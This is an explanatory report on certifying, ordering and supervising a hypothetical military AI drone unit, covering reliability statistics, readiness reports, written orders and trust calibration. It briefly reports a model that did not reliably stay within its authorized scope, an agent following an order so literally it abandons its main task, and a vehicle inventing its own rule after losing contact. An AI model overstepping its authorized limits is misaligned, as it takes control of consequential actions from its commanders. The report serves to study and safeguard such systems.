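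The intelligence sergeant adds that fog is forecast and that almost none of the software's test images contained fog. The lawyer has no objection as long as the drones carry only cameras. If some were armed, she would point out that the new crossing lies outside the three kilometers of riverbank that the approval covers.

The AI planning officer combines these answers and tells the commander that the unit can watch the ford properly or both crossings badly. She recommends leaving the drones at the ford and sending human scouts downstream. He may overrule her, perhaps because the scouts are exhausted, but he would know the risk.

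Without her, each section would still know its part of the answer. But the commander might approve a map showing 24 drones and two guarded crossings, then learn after midnight that only one drone was looking for the enemy downstream, in fog.

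## Qualifying an AI unit and reporting its readiness

The invented brigade's staff knew that its drones could watch an open riverbank and that almost nobody had tested them in fog. Someone has to establish such facts before a staff can use them to plan. The US military already does this for human units by assessing them against a list of tasks, and most of that method also suits an AI unit. The main difference is that one good performance is weaker evidence about the next for software than for a human unit.

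### How a human unit qualifies

An Army unit has a list of mission-essential tasks, which are the things it must be able to do in war. An infantry company's list might include attacking and defending an area. Each task has conditions, such as darkness or an enemy with armored vehicles, and standards, such as how soon the company must be in position. The company practices the task, then outside evaluators grade it as it performs the task in full. Its commanders use the result to rate the company as trained, practiced or untrained in that task.

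The commander includes the ratings in a regular readiness report, along with how many of the unit's people and how much of its equipment are present, and how much of the equipment works. The weakest of these areas usually sets the unit's overall level, so a company with every soldier and rifle but little training gets a low overall level. The commander also reports whether the unit could do each essential task now, answering yes, qualified yes or no.

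Evaluators can grade only a few performances, so they have to infer how a unit will do in other conditions. If a company defends a bridge well on a dry night, it will probably manage at a crossroads in the rain, because people carry a skill from one place to another. Software may not carry over what it learned in the same way. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that seems to recognize stop signs but actually brakes for a certain shade of red. Such a vehicle could pass every test on a range and later brake for any object of that color, such as a barn.

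### The test manual and what it leaves out

Testing happens in two stages. Developmental testing, which the guidebook covers, finds faults while engineers are still building a system. Operational testing, which *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers, shows whether ordinary troops can carry out a mission with the system in realistic conditions. According to CSIAC (2025), a defense information center, Defense Department manuals set requirements, and guidebooks explain how to meet them.

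As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department planned to extend it once test procedures for these methods matured. The invented unit's vision software was probably trained on labeled pictures, which is the kind of AI the manual covers best. But if the unit's planning agent runs on a language model, the manual doesn't cover the part that decides where the drones go.

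The guidebook partly fills this gap because it covers any military system that uses AI to act by itself in the physical world. A software-only unit that writes intelligence summaries would probably fall outside both documents, since the guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act. For now, the sensible course is to apply the manual's procedures to the planning agent, even though nobody designed them for it.

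### From a task to a certificate

The guidebook recommends task-based certification, in which testers certify a system for one task at a time and add tasks as it improves, much as a pilot earns ratings. They withhold certification for any task without enough evidence. Nichols similarly proposes using task certificates in the readiness assessments the department already makes.

The brigade first lists the tasks the unit must perform by breaking down the missions it expects to assign. To watch the river, the hypothetical unit must find vehicles, report them promptly, cover the gap when a drone drops out, and stay out of reserved airspace. The list should also include tasks that the brigade could take for granted with an infantry company, such as stopping when a supervisor orders it to.

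**Setting conditions and a standard.** The guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces can combine in billions or trillions of ways. Testers can't try them all, and repeating one set of conditions would reveal little about the rest. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual lists, reduces the number of trials needed. If ten conditions each have two settings, such as day or night, there are 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen trials can cover every pair of settings from different conditions. These trials can reveal a fault that appears only on cold nights, though they may miss one that also requires fog.

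The guidebook suggests setting the standard by comparing the system with trained people. This works only if somebody has measured how well those people perform. If the Army doesn't know how often human scouts miss a truck at night, the brigade has to choose a standard itself, perhaps requiring the unit to report at least 95 percent of crossings within two minutes.

The manual calls for independent test data that includes unfamiliar examples and faulty inputs. It requires that developers never see this data, because they could otherwise tune a model to pass the test. Nichols's suggestion that cyber units use public frameworks such as Cybench has the same problem, because a model may have trained on the published tasks.

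Testers must then evaluate the model inside the complete system, with the people who will use it. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small computer, which can change its performance, so results from a laboratory server do not establish how the drones will behave. Testers should also check their assumptions about the test conditions. Nichols describes three Anthropic evaluations that caused real-world incidents because a misconfiguration gave the models internet access after they were told in their prompts that they had none.

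Some faults are easier to find by analysis than by flight testing. Before one flight test of a drone controlled by a neural network, a team analyzed how its human and automated controls could interact dangerously. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the drone had already gone through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including problems with handoffs between the human and the software. The team made 49 changes to the test procedures.

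**Certifying and recording the version.** The certificate should name the task, the conditions, the standard and the software that passed. For the invented unit, it should list the versions of the planning agent and the vision software, the agent's standing instructions and tools, and the type of drone. The manual requires a model card, a short document that records a model's intended uses, limits and test results. According to the manual, training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models, so a retrained model needs a new version number even if its training data hasn't changed.

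### Why one overall score misleads

Nichols would use METR's task results as a starting point. METR is best known for a single number, the 50 percent time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent would succeed about half the time. Nichols compares judging a subordinate by this number to grading a team on an overnight operation by whether it got back for breakfast.

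METR's own figures support him. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A commander who knew only the time horizon might expect an even chance of success on a task that the model fails every time.

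Nichols finds the same unevenness in the raw results for Claude Mythos Preview. Besides the contrast between the 30-hour robotics task and the ten-second one, he reports that the model could write software exploits that would take an expert a working day, but failed a code-breaking challenge that no model in the suite has solved. METR's explanation of its method doesn't discuss these tasks, so the details depend on Nichols's reading of the data, but it does confirm the general pattern, which METR calls "jagged". METR runs each task six times, so "failed twice" on the ten-second task may mean two failures in six attempts, which would still be a poor record for such a short task.

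The overall score can also change while the model stays the same. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March and lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. The Decoder reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its suite has too few hard tasks, even though it raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January.

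These tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. None involves watching a river, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. The results are useful to a brigade mainly as a warning against relying on averages.

A single score for the drones' vision software could mislead in the same way. If ten of 1,000 images of the river contain a vehicle, software that always answers "no vehicle" is 99 percent accurate but misses every vehicle. The manual therefore also calls for recall, the share of actual vehicles that the software finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that even technical measures like these may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, a drone with excellent recall is little help if its warning reaches the brigade after the tanks have crossed.

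### How many trials are enough

Six successes in six attempts, as in the robotics task, look like strong evidence. They prove less than most people would guess.

If a unit succeeds with probability R each time, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A unit that falls short of the standard can still get lucky, so testers keep adding trials until luck becomes an unlikely explanation. For 95 percent confidence, they want at most a 5 percent chance that a unit below the standard would pass. If they allow no failures, the number of trials they need is:

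n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and testers round the answer up. For 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) is 58.4, so they need 59 clean trials. For 99 percent reliability at the same confidence, they need 299. Six clean trials establish a reliability of only about 61 percent at that confidence.

| Reliability of each step | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Chance that ten such steps all succeed |
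|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 11% |
| 90% | 29 | 35% |
| 95% | 59 | 60% |
| 99% | 299 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 99% |

The last column matters because missions have many steps. If the invented unit must complete ten steps in a row and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, the mission succeeds about 60 percent of the time. For the mission to succeed 95 percent of the time, each step would need a success rate of about 99.5 percent, and proving that would take 585 trials of every step without a failure. Testing the whole mission 59 times without a failure would support the same claim with far less work, and would also catch faults that appear only when one step leads into another.

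A rule that allows no failures often rejects good units. A unit with a true reliability of 99 percent has about a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. Testers can instead plan from the start for 93 trials with one failure allowed, which proves the same 95 percent and lets that unit pass about three times in four. They shouldn't switch to this rule after seeing a failure, because that would give a bad unit a second chance to pass by luck.

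All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the mission. Fifty-nine flights on one clear evening share the same light, wind and terrain, so they provide little more evidence about weather than a single flight would. Fifty-nine trials without a failure on a desert range could support a claim about deserts, but they would prove almost nothing about a foggy river. METR does not publish a 99 percent time horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks and the result would depend heavily on any faulty ones. A brigade that claims a 99 percent success rate for a complicated mission should expect close scrutiny of its tests.

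### Why 24 drones are not 24 subordinates

If the hypothetical unit successfully flies all 24 drones on three test missions, the result is closer to three successful trials of vehicle recognition than to 72. The drones all run the same vision software and follow the same planning agent, so if an unfamiliar camouflage net keeps one drone from recognizing a vehicle, it will probably affect the others too. The 72 flights could be fair evidence about mechanical breakdowns, because the drones have separate motors and batteries.

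The same mistake can make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose three drones watch the ford and each misses one vehicle in ten. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only one vehicle in 1,000. If every miss comes from a camouflage pattern that the model doesn't recognize, all three would miss the same one vehicle in ten. The actual rate is usually between these figures, and measuring it requires trials in which several drones look at the same target.

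People who train together also share blind spots, but their eyesight, experience and attention vary, while copies of a model differ only in the inputs they receive.

Testers can reduce shared failure by putting a second model on some of the drones. This roughly doubles the testing and may help less than expected if both models were trained on similar photographs. Heat-sensing cameras would probably help more, since paint that hides a truck from an ordinary camera may not hide the heat of its engine.

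Identical copies do help testers in one way, because a lesson from one unit applies to all of them. When a drone in another brigade fails to detect a camouflaged truck, the certifying official can suspend that task the same day for every unit with the same software. Nichols compares this to retesting an entire missile force after one officer's misconduct.

### When a certificate stops being valid

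A human unit loses skill gradually as people leave and forget, but an AI unit can keep its skill through a year in storage and then lose its certificate as soon as someone installs new software. The manual requires program managers to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, but it does not specify what those criteria should be.

After an update, testers should repeat the tasks that depend most directly on the changed part. New vision software needs new recognition trials in every certified condition, while a new planning agent needs trials of how it manages airspace, handles lost contact and reassigns drones. After either change, testers should also run some complete missions and a short set of checks on everything else, such as halting on command, because retraining can alter behavior that the engineers didn't mean to change. Trials of the old version count toward the 59 for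 the new one only if testers can show that the two behave alike.

Repeating 59 live missions for each task every month would leave the unit little time for anything else. The manual encourages automated tests and allows simulation to supplement live data if testers first check how well the simulation matches reality. A reasonable compromise would be to run hundreds of simulated missions overnight and a few live ones the next day. The manual also calls for the ability to return to an earlier version. If the brigade does so, the old certificate should become valid again, provided the place and the enemy have not changed.

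A new theater can invalidate a certificate without any change in software. The guidebook mentions a surveillance aircraft that relies on satellite navigation and is sent to a war where the enemy jams the signals, and a vehicle used on American roads that has to drive on the left in Britain. Human operators often make up for such changes. Aircrews, for example, learned to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets. When nobody is continuously operating the system, testers have to find out in advance whether it can adapt. If the invented unit moved to a new river, it might need only a few trials to confirm that the banks look similar, but if it moved to a city, almost every task would need new trials.

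Enemy adaptation is the hardest change to notice, because the unit and its location stay the same. Once the enemy learns that the drones recognize trucks by their outline, it can tie branches to the trucks. The guidebook recommends red teams, people who play the enemy and try to make a fielded system fail. The manual also recommends monitoring for data drift, which occurs when inputs no longer resemble those the model learned from. Steady improvement on a home range offers little reassurance, because most statistical models of that improvement do not account for a changing environment.

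Some systems may eventually learn during missions, which could help against an enemy who changes tactics. But tests of such a system show only how it behaved when tested. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid everything brown. Until testers can check such changes quickly, the invented unit should keep its models fixed during missions and update them only between missions.

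### Signs of a hollow certificate

A certificate can have every signature and still tell a commander very little. Any of these signs should prompt her to ask for the test records:

- It gives the whole unit one score and doesn't list tasks.
- It leaves out the software version, or names one that is no longer installed.
- The trials all took place on one range or in one season.
- The developers chose the test scenarios or saw them beforehand.
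- It counts each drone's flight as a separate trial of the shared software.
- The supplier's engineers ran the unit during the test, and the soldiers who will supervise it did not.
- Testers repeated failed trials and reported only the successes.
- It lists no condition in which the unit performed badly. Testers who never found a limit probably didn't look hard enough.
- Nothing in it explains which changes would require a new test.

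### Reporting the invented unit's readiness

An AI unit can report its readiness using the same three answers as a human unit, with the evidence beside each one. These results are invented, and each trial is a separate test of the whole unit.

| Task | Clean trials on the current version | Reliability shown at 95% confidence | Could the unit do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report vehicles on an open riverbank in clear weather | 59 | 95% | Yes |
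| Do the same in fog | 6 | 61% | No |
| Keep watching after losing six drones | 29 | 90% | Qualified yes |
| Halt when a supervisor orders it | 299 | 99% | Yes |
| Follow its orders after losing contact | 0 | None | No |

The unit may have passed the lost-contact task many times with its previous planning agent, but the brigade has just installed a new one and testers haven't reached that task yet. They have tested halting on command most often because a failure could be dangerous and each trial takes only seconds.

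Nichols wants the department to add to the report how many agents a unit has, who has authority over them and which missions they have qualified for. The report would also include how many further agents they create and how many tasks they generate that no human wrote. These last two figures would help the department check whether the unit still matches the one that testers saw. If the planning agent never created more than five helpers during the tests and now creates 40, the certificate probably no longer covers what it is doing.

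The older parts of the readiness report can fail to show this. On the morning after an update, the invented unit still has its four supervisors and 24 working drones, so its personnel and equipment figures look perfect. Since the weakest area sets the overall level, that level would be correct, but only if the commander treats untested software as missing training.

Commanders may be reluctant to report readiness honestly after a software update. Their unit's rating would fall after every update and recover as testers worked through their list of tests, which could look like poor management to a division headquarters used to human units. Some commanders would put off useful updates, and others would carry the old ratings over to the new software. The division could make honest reporting easier by treating the drop as it treats aircraft in scheduled maintenance, and by asking only when the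 retesting will finish.

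## Writing orders that an AI unit can carry out

Once a brigade knows which tasks its AI unit has passed, someone has to write the unit an order. US military orders are deliberately short. Matei and Reed (2025) explain in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that Army planners sift a great deal of information but pass down only the essential tasks and instructions. A captain can work from a single page because he already knows most of what it leaves out. An AI unit may not know it, or may fill the gaps in unexpected ways.

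### The parts of an order

A US Army order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The execution paragraph contains the commander's intent, the tasks, the limits and the coordination with other units. The last paragraph covers who is in charge and how to reach them. An AI unit can use some of this almost as a human company would, but the staff has to rewrite the rest.

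| Part | Wording for an infantry company | Can an AI unit use it as written? | What the staff should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | "Expect enemy armor from the east after dark" | Partly | The time and source of each fact, and what to do if the cameras contradict it |
| Mission | "Watch the ford tonight to give early warning" | Nearly | Coordinates, start and end times, and a task the unit has passed |
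| Intent | "The enemy must stay on the far bank until the division has withdrawn" | Only if its agent can plan from a stated purpose | Which goal comes first when two conflict |
| Tasks | "Observe the ford and its approaches" | No | A standard the unit can measure, such as a minimum number of drones |
| Limits | "Avoid harm to civilians" | No | Distances and times, and a person to judge what the software can't recognize |
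| Coordination | "Coordinate with the artillery" | No | The airspace blocks to avoid, or a supervisor who will make the call |
| Reporting | "Report significant activity" | No | What counts, how soon to report it, and to whom |

Mistakes in the situation paragraph are easy to underestimate. A captain who reads that a bridge is down and then sees trucks crossing it will doubt the order, but an agent may keep planning as if the bridge were down. The real-world incidents that Nichols describes in Anthropic's evaluations also involved prompts that misdescribed the situation.

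Intent is the most disputed row. In 2020, Robert Bunker answered "Yes and No" to whether machines can use intent and whether they can use mission orders. Hepworth and colleagues later changed both answers to "Yes". They based this on a story they wrote about an imaginary vehicle, so the new answers are a forecast about future machines and not evidence of what current ones can do. A brigade should rely on intent only where testers have seen the agent change a plan for the right reason.

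### What a human subordinate adds

The Air Force strategist John Boyd thought the secret of German command lay in "what's unstated or not communicated to one another", according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*. Shared training like that of Moltke's officers made it possible to leave things unsaid, and US doctrine also relies on such training. Matei and Reed quote the Army's manual on mission command, which calls for competent subordinates working in "mutual trust and shared understanding".

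A captain fills in some details of an order from his training. If he is ordered to watch a ford, he posts sentries in shifts, keeps a few soldiers in reserve and guards his own flanks. The brigade can give an AI unit equivalent guidance in standing instructions for every mission.

Common sense is harder to write down. The captain knows that after heavy rain the ford may be too deep to cross, so the enemy will probably try somewhere else. He also knows when to set his task aside. In *Meaningful human command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt describes such a case, in which an uncrewed vessel comes near a stranded ship carrying the commander's fellow citizens. Helping them could reveal the vessel's position. Devitt concludes that commanders have to plan as carefully for what a system will not do as for what it will.

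The captain also knows his colonel's preferences. If she has complained all month about missed sightings, he will report a doubtful shadow on the far bank. An agent needs those preferences written in the order, for example that the brigade would rather have ten false alarms than one missed crossing.

Devitt points out that a close look at the enemy may be worth the loss of a small drone, so commanders can order an AI unit to take risks they would not ask a human scout to take. But the order then has to state how many drones the unit may lose.

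Devitt expects orders for autonomous systems to be more analytical than orders for humans, with many more options and authorized courses of action. But she also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Every extra instruction can contradict another or go out of date during the night. The staff should give detailed instructions only where a wrong guess would have serious consequences, and leave the agent free to choose flight paths and charging times.

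### One ambiguous phrase

Suppose the brigade's first draft includes "keep contact with enemy vehicles". An infantry captain would take this to mean he shouldn't lose sight of the enemy at the ford.

At one in the morning an enemy truck drives up to the water, turns around and heads south. The planning agent sends three drones after it, and three more when it enters a wood, which leaves none over the ford. The agent has complied with the phrase, and the enemy's tanks can now cross unseen.

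The corrected order should read, "Keep at least four drones over the ford. Follow a departing vehicle with one drone at most, and turn back at the edge of the marked area." This ranks the two tasks and limits the second. A clear statement of purpose might have been enough, because a capable agent would infer that chasing the truck left the ford open, but the brigade wouldn't want to test that for the first time during the night's operation.

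Staff officers can catch many such phrases by asking someone who did not write the order to look for the most harmful thing the unit could do while still obeying it.

### An order for the invented unit

The following order is invented. It assumes that 12 of the 24 drones carry weapons that don't shorten their flights, that the Army has approved a design in which supervisors select every target, and that the unit has since passed its lost-contact trials. "You" means the planning agent.

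1. **Situation.** At 18:00, scouts saw enemy armored vehicles six kilometers east of the river. Our rear guard will cross the ford from east to west by 22:00. If you see anything that contradicts this paragraph, tell a supervisor.
2. **Purpose.** The brigade must learn of any crossing in time to block it, until the division finishes withdrawing at 06:00. A false alarm is better than a missed crossing.
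3. **Area and time.** Watch the three kilometers of riverbank marked on the map from 20:00 to 06:00. Stay out of the airspace blocks marked for artillery and helicopters.
4. **Tasks.** Keep at least four drones over the ford. Report any vehicle within 200 meters of the east bank within two minutes. Follow a departing vehicle with one drone at most, and turn back at the edge of the marked area.
5. **Permitted targets.** Only enemy armored vehicles entering the ford from the east, and only after a supervisor has confirmed that the rear guard is across. A supervisor selects each target. You may choose which armed drone to send.
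6. **Stopping.** Break off an attack if a supervisor orders it, if the vehicle leaves the marked area, or if you lose track of it. The supervisor watches for civilians and for crews trying to surrender, because your software has not passed tests on either.
7. **Refer to a supervisor.** Ask before you leave the area, drop below four drones over the ford, or act where two parts of this order conflict. Keep watching the ford while you wait. Report at once if fewer than 16 drones can fly, or if fog hides the far bank.
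8. **Lost communications with the supervisors.** Start no attacks and break off any under way. Keep watching and recording, and try to reach a supervisor every minute. If you see a crossing and can't reach anyone, land a camera drone beside the infantry company west of the ford with the pictures.
9. **Lost communications between you and a drone.** The drone breaks off any attack, locks its weapon, waits five minutes for the link to return, and then flies home by the marked route.
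10. **Reports.** Every 30 minutes, send the number of drones over the ford, the visibility and any sightings, even if there are none.

The figure of 16 in the seventh paragraph comes from the drones' charging cycle, which allows only a quarter of them to be over the river at any moment. With all 24 drones working, the unit can lose eight before it has to ask for help.

Nichols observes that the department already writes orders that set abort criteria, escalation thresholds and acceptable risks in advance, so paragraphs six to eight would look familiar to any staff officer. The ninth would be unfamiliar, because a captain whose company loses its radio can still shout orders to his own soldiers.

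### Giving orders by speech and text

An agent has to turn an order like this into separate instructions for each drone. The Pentagon's main attempt to build software that does this is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, opened a $100 million prize challenge to develop it, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) wants software that accepts a commander's intent by voice, text or touch and translates it into instructions that machines can execute. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the warfare group, asked for plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". In theory, one service member without special training could direct a whole group of vehicles (Breaking Defense, 2026).

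ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes a competition with live tests and increasingly difficult rounds, in which companies that fail a round are eliminated. Evaluators consider whether the software reduces the operator's workload and works with different kinds of vehicle. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department announced on 19 November that the program had advanced, but it will publish results only when the challenge ends. Until then, outsiders can't tell how often the software misinterprets an order.

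The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) describes a bid led by Applied Intuition, in which Noda AI supplies the software that controls the drones. According to unnamed sources, OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no role in drone flight, weapons integration or targeting authority. OpenAI called its involvement cursory. The restriction is sensible, but a translation error can still change what the drones do. If a supervisor says "don't follow the truck past the road" and the model drops the last three words, the control software will carry out the wrong order.

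In a public demonstration, Scout AI's Fury software took a goal in plain English, drew up a plan for a ground vehicle and several drones, and waited for a person to approve it, Tampa Free Press' *One Voice, Many Machines* reports. It then gave each vehicle its task in natural language and adjusted the tasks as the situation changed, according to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*. The company says it filmed the demonstration without computer-generated images or manual piloting. A film of one successful run is evidence that the method can work, but a brigade would also need to know how often the software fails and how it performs under radio jamming.

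TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* questions whether voice input makes command faster or adds another layer. Typing is probably better for a long order because the supervisor can reread it. Speech suits short corrections, but short commands again leave some of the meaning unstated. In an imagined scene in Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*, a watch officer tells a group of underwater vehicles, "Maintain surveillance and report contacts." A human crew would know which area he meant, how long to watch it, and whether a fishing boat counts as a contact.

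The approval step in Scout AI's demonstration is a good safeguard against misreadings. In Hepworth and colleagues' story, the vehicle also repeats its route and main constraints to the commander before it leaves. Armies call this a back brief. An agent might repeat an order perfectly and still plan something else, so the supervisor should ask to see the flight schedule and test the agent on a few cases, such as a truck turning south while two drones are charging.

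### Keeping an agent within its limits

An agent can understand a limit and still not keep to it. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, as Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Those tests don't show how often a drone unit would leave its assigned stretch of river, but they are reason enough for a brigade not to rely only on a written order to keep an armed drone out of a village.

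The alternative is to write the most important limits as data, such as coordinates, heights, times and a list of allowed commands. A separate program then checks every command before a drone carries it out. If the agent orders a drone across the boundary, the program rejects the command, whatever the agent's reasons. Uncrewed Systems reports that Scout AI's orchestrator enforces limits on timing, mission phases and authorities across the fleet. A brigade should ask whether the model that makes the plan also checks the commands, because a model that has misread the order might approve its own mistake.

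Fixed limits work only for things that a drone can measure. A program can enforce a height limit of 100 meters, but not an order like "don't alarm the villagers". A limit can also be wrong. If a flood makes the ford impassable and the enemy crosses 300 meters beyond the boundary, the drones will still turn back at the line.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University propose a more flexible method in *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion essay in Breaking Defense. They argue that human approval of a strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They would build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights, so that it also influences every earlier choice.

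The model sorts an agent's behavior by how often it changes. A(f) is the agent's behavior at frequency f. Low frequencies cover lasting matters such as intent and policy, and high frequencies cover quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens the behavior at each frequency, and S(f) is the system's resulting behavior. On the simplest reading, S(f) = W(f) × A(f). Watching the ford would be a low-frequency behavior with a weight near 1. Chasing a truck would be a high-frequency behavior, and a weight of 0.2 would reduce the agent's tendency to do it to a fifth.

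The essay does not define S(f) consistently. The text calls it the system's resulting behavior, but the figure caption calls it "supervisory constraints". Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. An order to halt, for example, is a sudden change, and nobody would want the software to weaken it. Annett and Giordano allow the weights to strengthen some fast behavior depending on context, but someone must still decide which behavior and in what context, which is most of the work of writing an order. They report no trial. Weights may turn out to be useful for preferences, such as concealment over speed, but they are the wrong tool for a prohibition, because a strong enough competing reason can outweigh it.

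### Advance control directives

Devitt suggests that a commander could make decisions in advance by signing an "advance control directive" for a period when an autonomous system acts too fast, too slowly or too far away for anyone to supervise it. This would work like the advance care directive a patient signs to tell doctors which treatments to give if the patient later can't decide. Hepworth and colleagues took the phrase "meaningful human command" from Devitt but use it for a looser arrangement, in which the machine works out its own actions within the commander's intent.

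The planning before the document is signed matters as much as the document itself. A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and others runs the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow. For the invented unit, they could compress a ten-hour watch into half an hour and pause whenever the agent had to make a choice. For a cyber defense that reacts in milliseconds, they would slow the simulation down. They then write down which choices the system may make and under what conditions.

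Devitt lists nine things a directive might contain:

- a description of the system
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the missions it may perform
- its legal obligations and other rules
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which behavior
- safety procedures
- what to do with damaged machines
- the records it must keep

The invented order fails this checklist, because nobody has decided what should happen to an armed drone that comes down on the far bank.

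Devitt acknowledges a warning in the medical comparison, since considerable evidence suggests that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and few people can foresee the choices they will face. War is at least as hard to foresee. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't be able to change its mind or depart from the actions they authorized. People can still restrict a machine's functions. The claim that it can't depart from its orders was a fair description of most military software in 2023, but the GPT-6.1 Astra tests make it hard to assume this of a planning agent built on a leading model. A directive for such an agent therefore needs to be backed by fixed limits.

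Preparing a directive would also take days or weeks, and the brigade may have only an hour. It is more practical to prepare a general directive for river watches while the unit is still at home. The order for a particular night would then only need to add the place, the times, the friendly forces and any exceptions.

### When the link fails

The story by Hepworth and colleagues shows how a reasonable order can fail to cover this case. A commander sends a wounded soldier to a field hospital on an uncrewed vehicle. He tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when he hears about it later.

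Hepworth and colleagues treat this as mission command working well, and a good sergeant would probably have done the same. But the order covered only what the vehicle should report, not what it should do if the report failed, so the vehicle made up its own rule. The same reasoning could have justified a 40 percent detour through a minefield. One more sentence would have fixed the order: "If you can't reach me within two minutes, you may add up to 10 percent; beyond that, return to the medic."

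Each method of giving orders leaves a cut-off unit with something different.

| Approach | What it gains when the unit is cut off | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language intent that an agent interprets | The agent can respond to events nobody foresaw | Nobody can correct a misreading, and a drone that loses the agent loses the interpretation too |
| Fixed limits stored on each drone | They work without any link | Nobody can move a limit that no longer fits |
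| Advance control directive | The unit has decisions that people made with time to think | It has no answer for a case the planners missed |
| Synthesized command and control | The commander's priorities still influence each choice | Nobody can adjust the weights, and the method is untested |

The second line of that table matters because of where the agent runs. If the invented unit's planning agent is on a computer at brigade headquarters, jamming over the river cuts the drones off from it. The drones can then follow only the instructions already stored on them, however well the agent can apply the commander's intent. That is why the ninth paragraph of the order is simple. Putting a smaller agent on each drone would allow a more complex instruction, but testers would have to qualify that agent separately.

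The order also replaces one risk with another. If the enemy jams both links, every drone goes home within minutes and the ford is left unguarded. An enemy who has watched the unit for a few nights may well notice this. Because the camera drones can't attack anyone, the brigade could let them stay over the river until their batteries run low. It could also put two soldiers with a field telephone on the near bank.

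When the link comes back, the supervisor should get the record of what the unit did while she was out of contact before she gives new instructions. The record should include which drones are missing and which weapons the unit used. Without it, she may send the agent back to a plan that it had good reason to abandon.

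## Deciding how far to trust an AI unit in the field

At 2 a.m. the hypothetical unit's planning agent reports vehicles at the ford, and a supervisor must decide whether to wake the infantry company. The unit's certificate shows how often such reports were correct in tests, but it can't show whether this one is. She will make dozens of these decisions before dawn. The brigade benefits from the unit only if she acts on most of the correct reports and stops most of the incorrect ones.

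### Too much trust and too little

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance in the current conditions warrants. The invented unit has tested well on clear nights but has barely been tested in fog. A supervisor with calibrated trust would therefore wake the company if a drone detected the vehicles in clear weather, but would send another drone for a closer look if the first detected them through fog.

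The right amount of trust also depends on the task. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use words for trust to describe four qualities: being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. A targeting system could find and hit vehicles every time without accounting for nearby civilians. It would be reliable and capable, but a peacekeeping force would have good reason to distrust it.

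Over-reliance means acting on a system's output more than its performance justifies, and automation bias is a common cause. Over-reliance can lead a supervisor to act on a false report, or to miss a crossing because she had stopped looking and the agent raised no alarm. Signs of it appear before anything goes wrong. She approves recommendations faster each night, stops opening the video behind them, and can't explain afterwards why she accepted one. Her log shows hardly any rejections, even in weather in which the software performed poorly in tests.

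Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people ignore a system that would have helped them. It is harder to notice than over-reliance because it looks like caution. Researchers call one form of it algorithm aversion, a preference for one's own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm does better. A supervisor who mutes the alerts, or sends tired scouts to confirm sightings from a unit that has been right all month, is probably underusing it. A commander who grounds the drones for a week after one bad night is probably underusing them too.

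Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so a supervisor can have one without the other. One supervisor may distrust the drones but rely on them because she has no other way to see the far bank. Another may say she trusts them but still check everything. In *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, the properties of a system that give people grounds to trust it.

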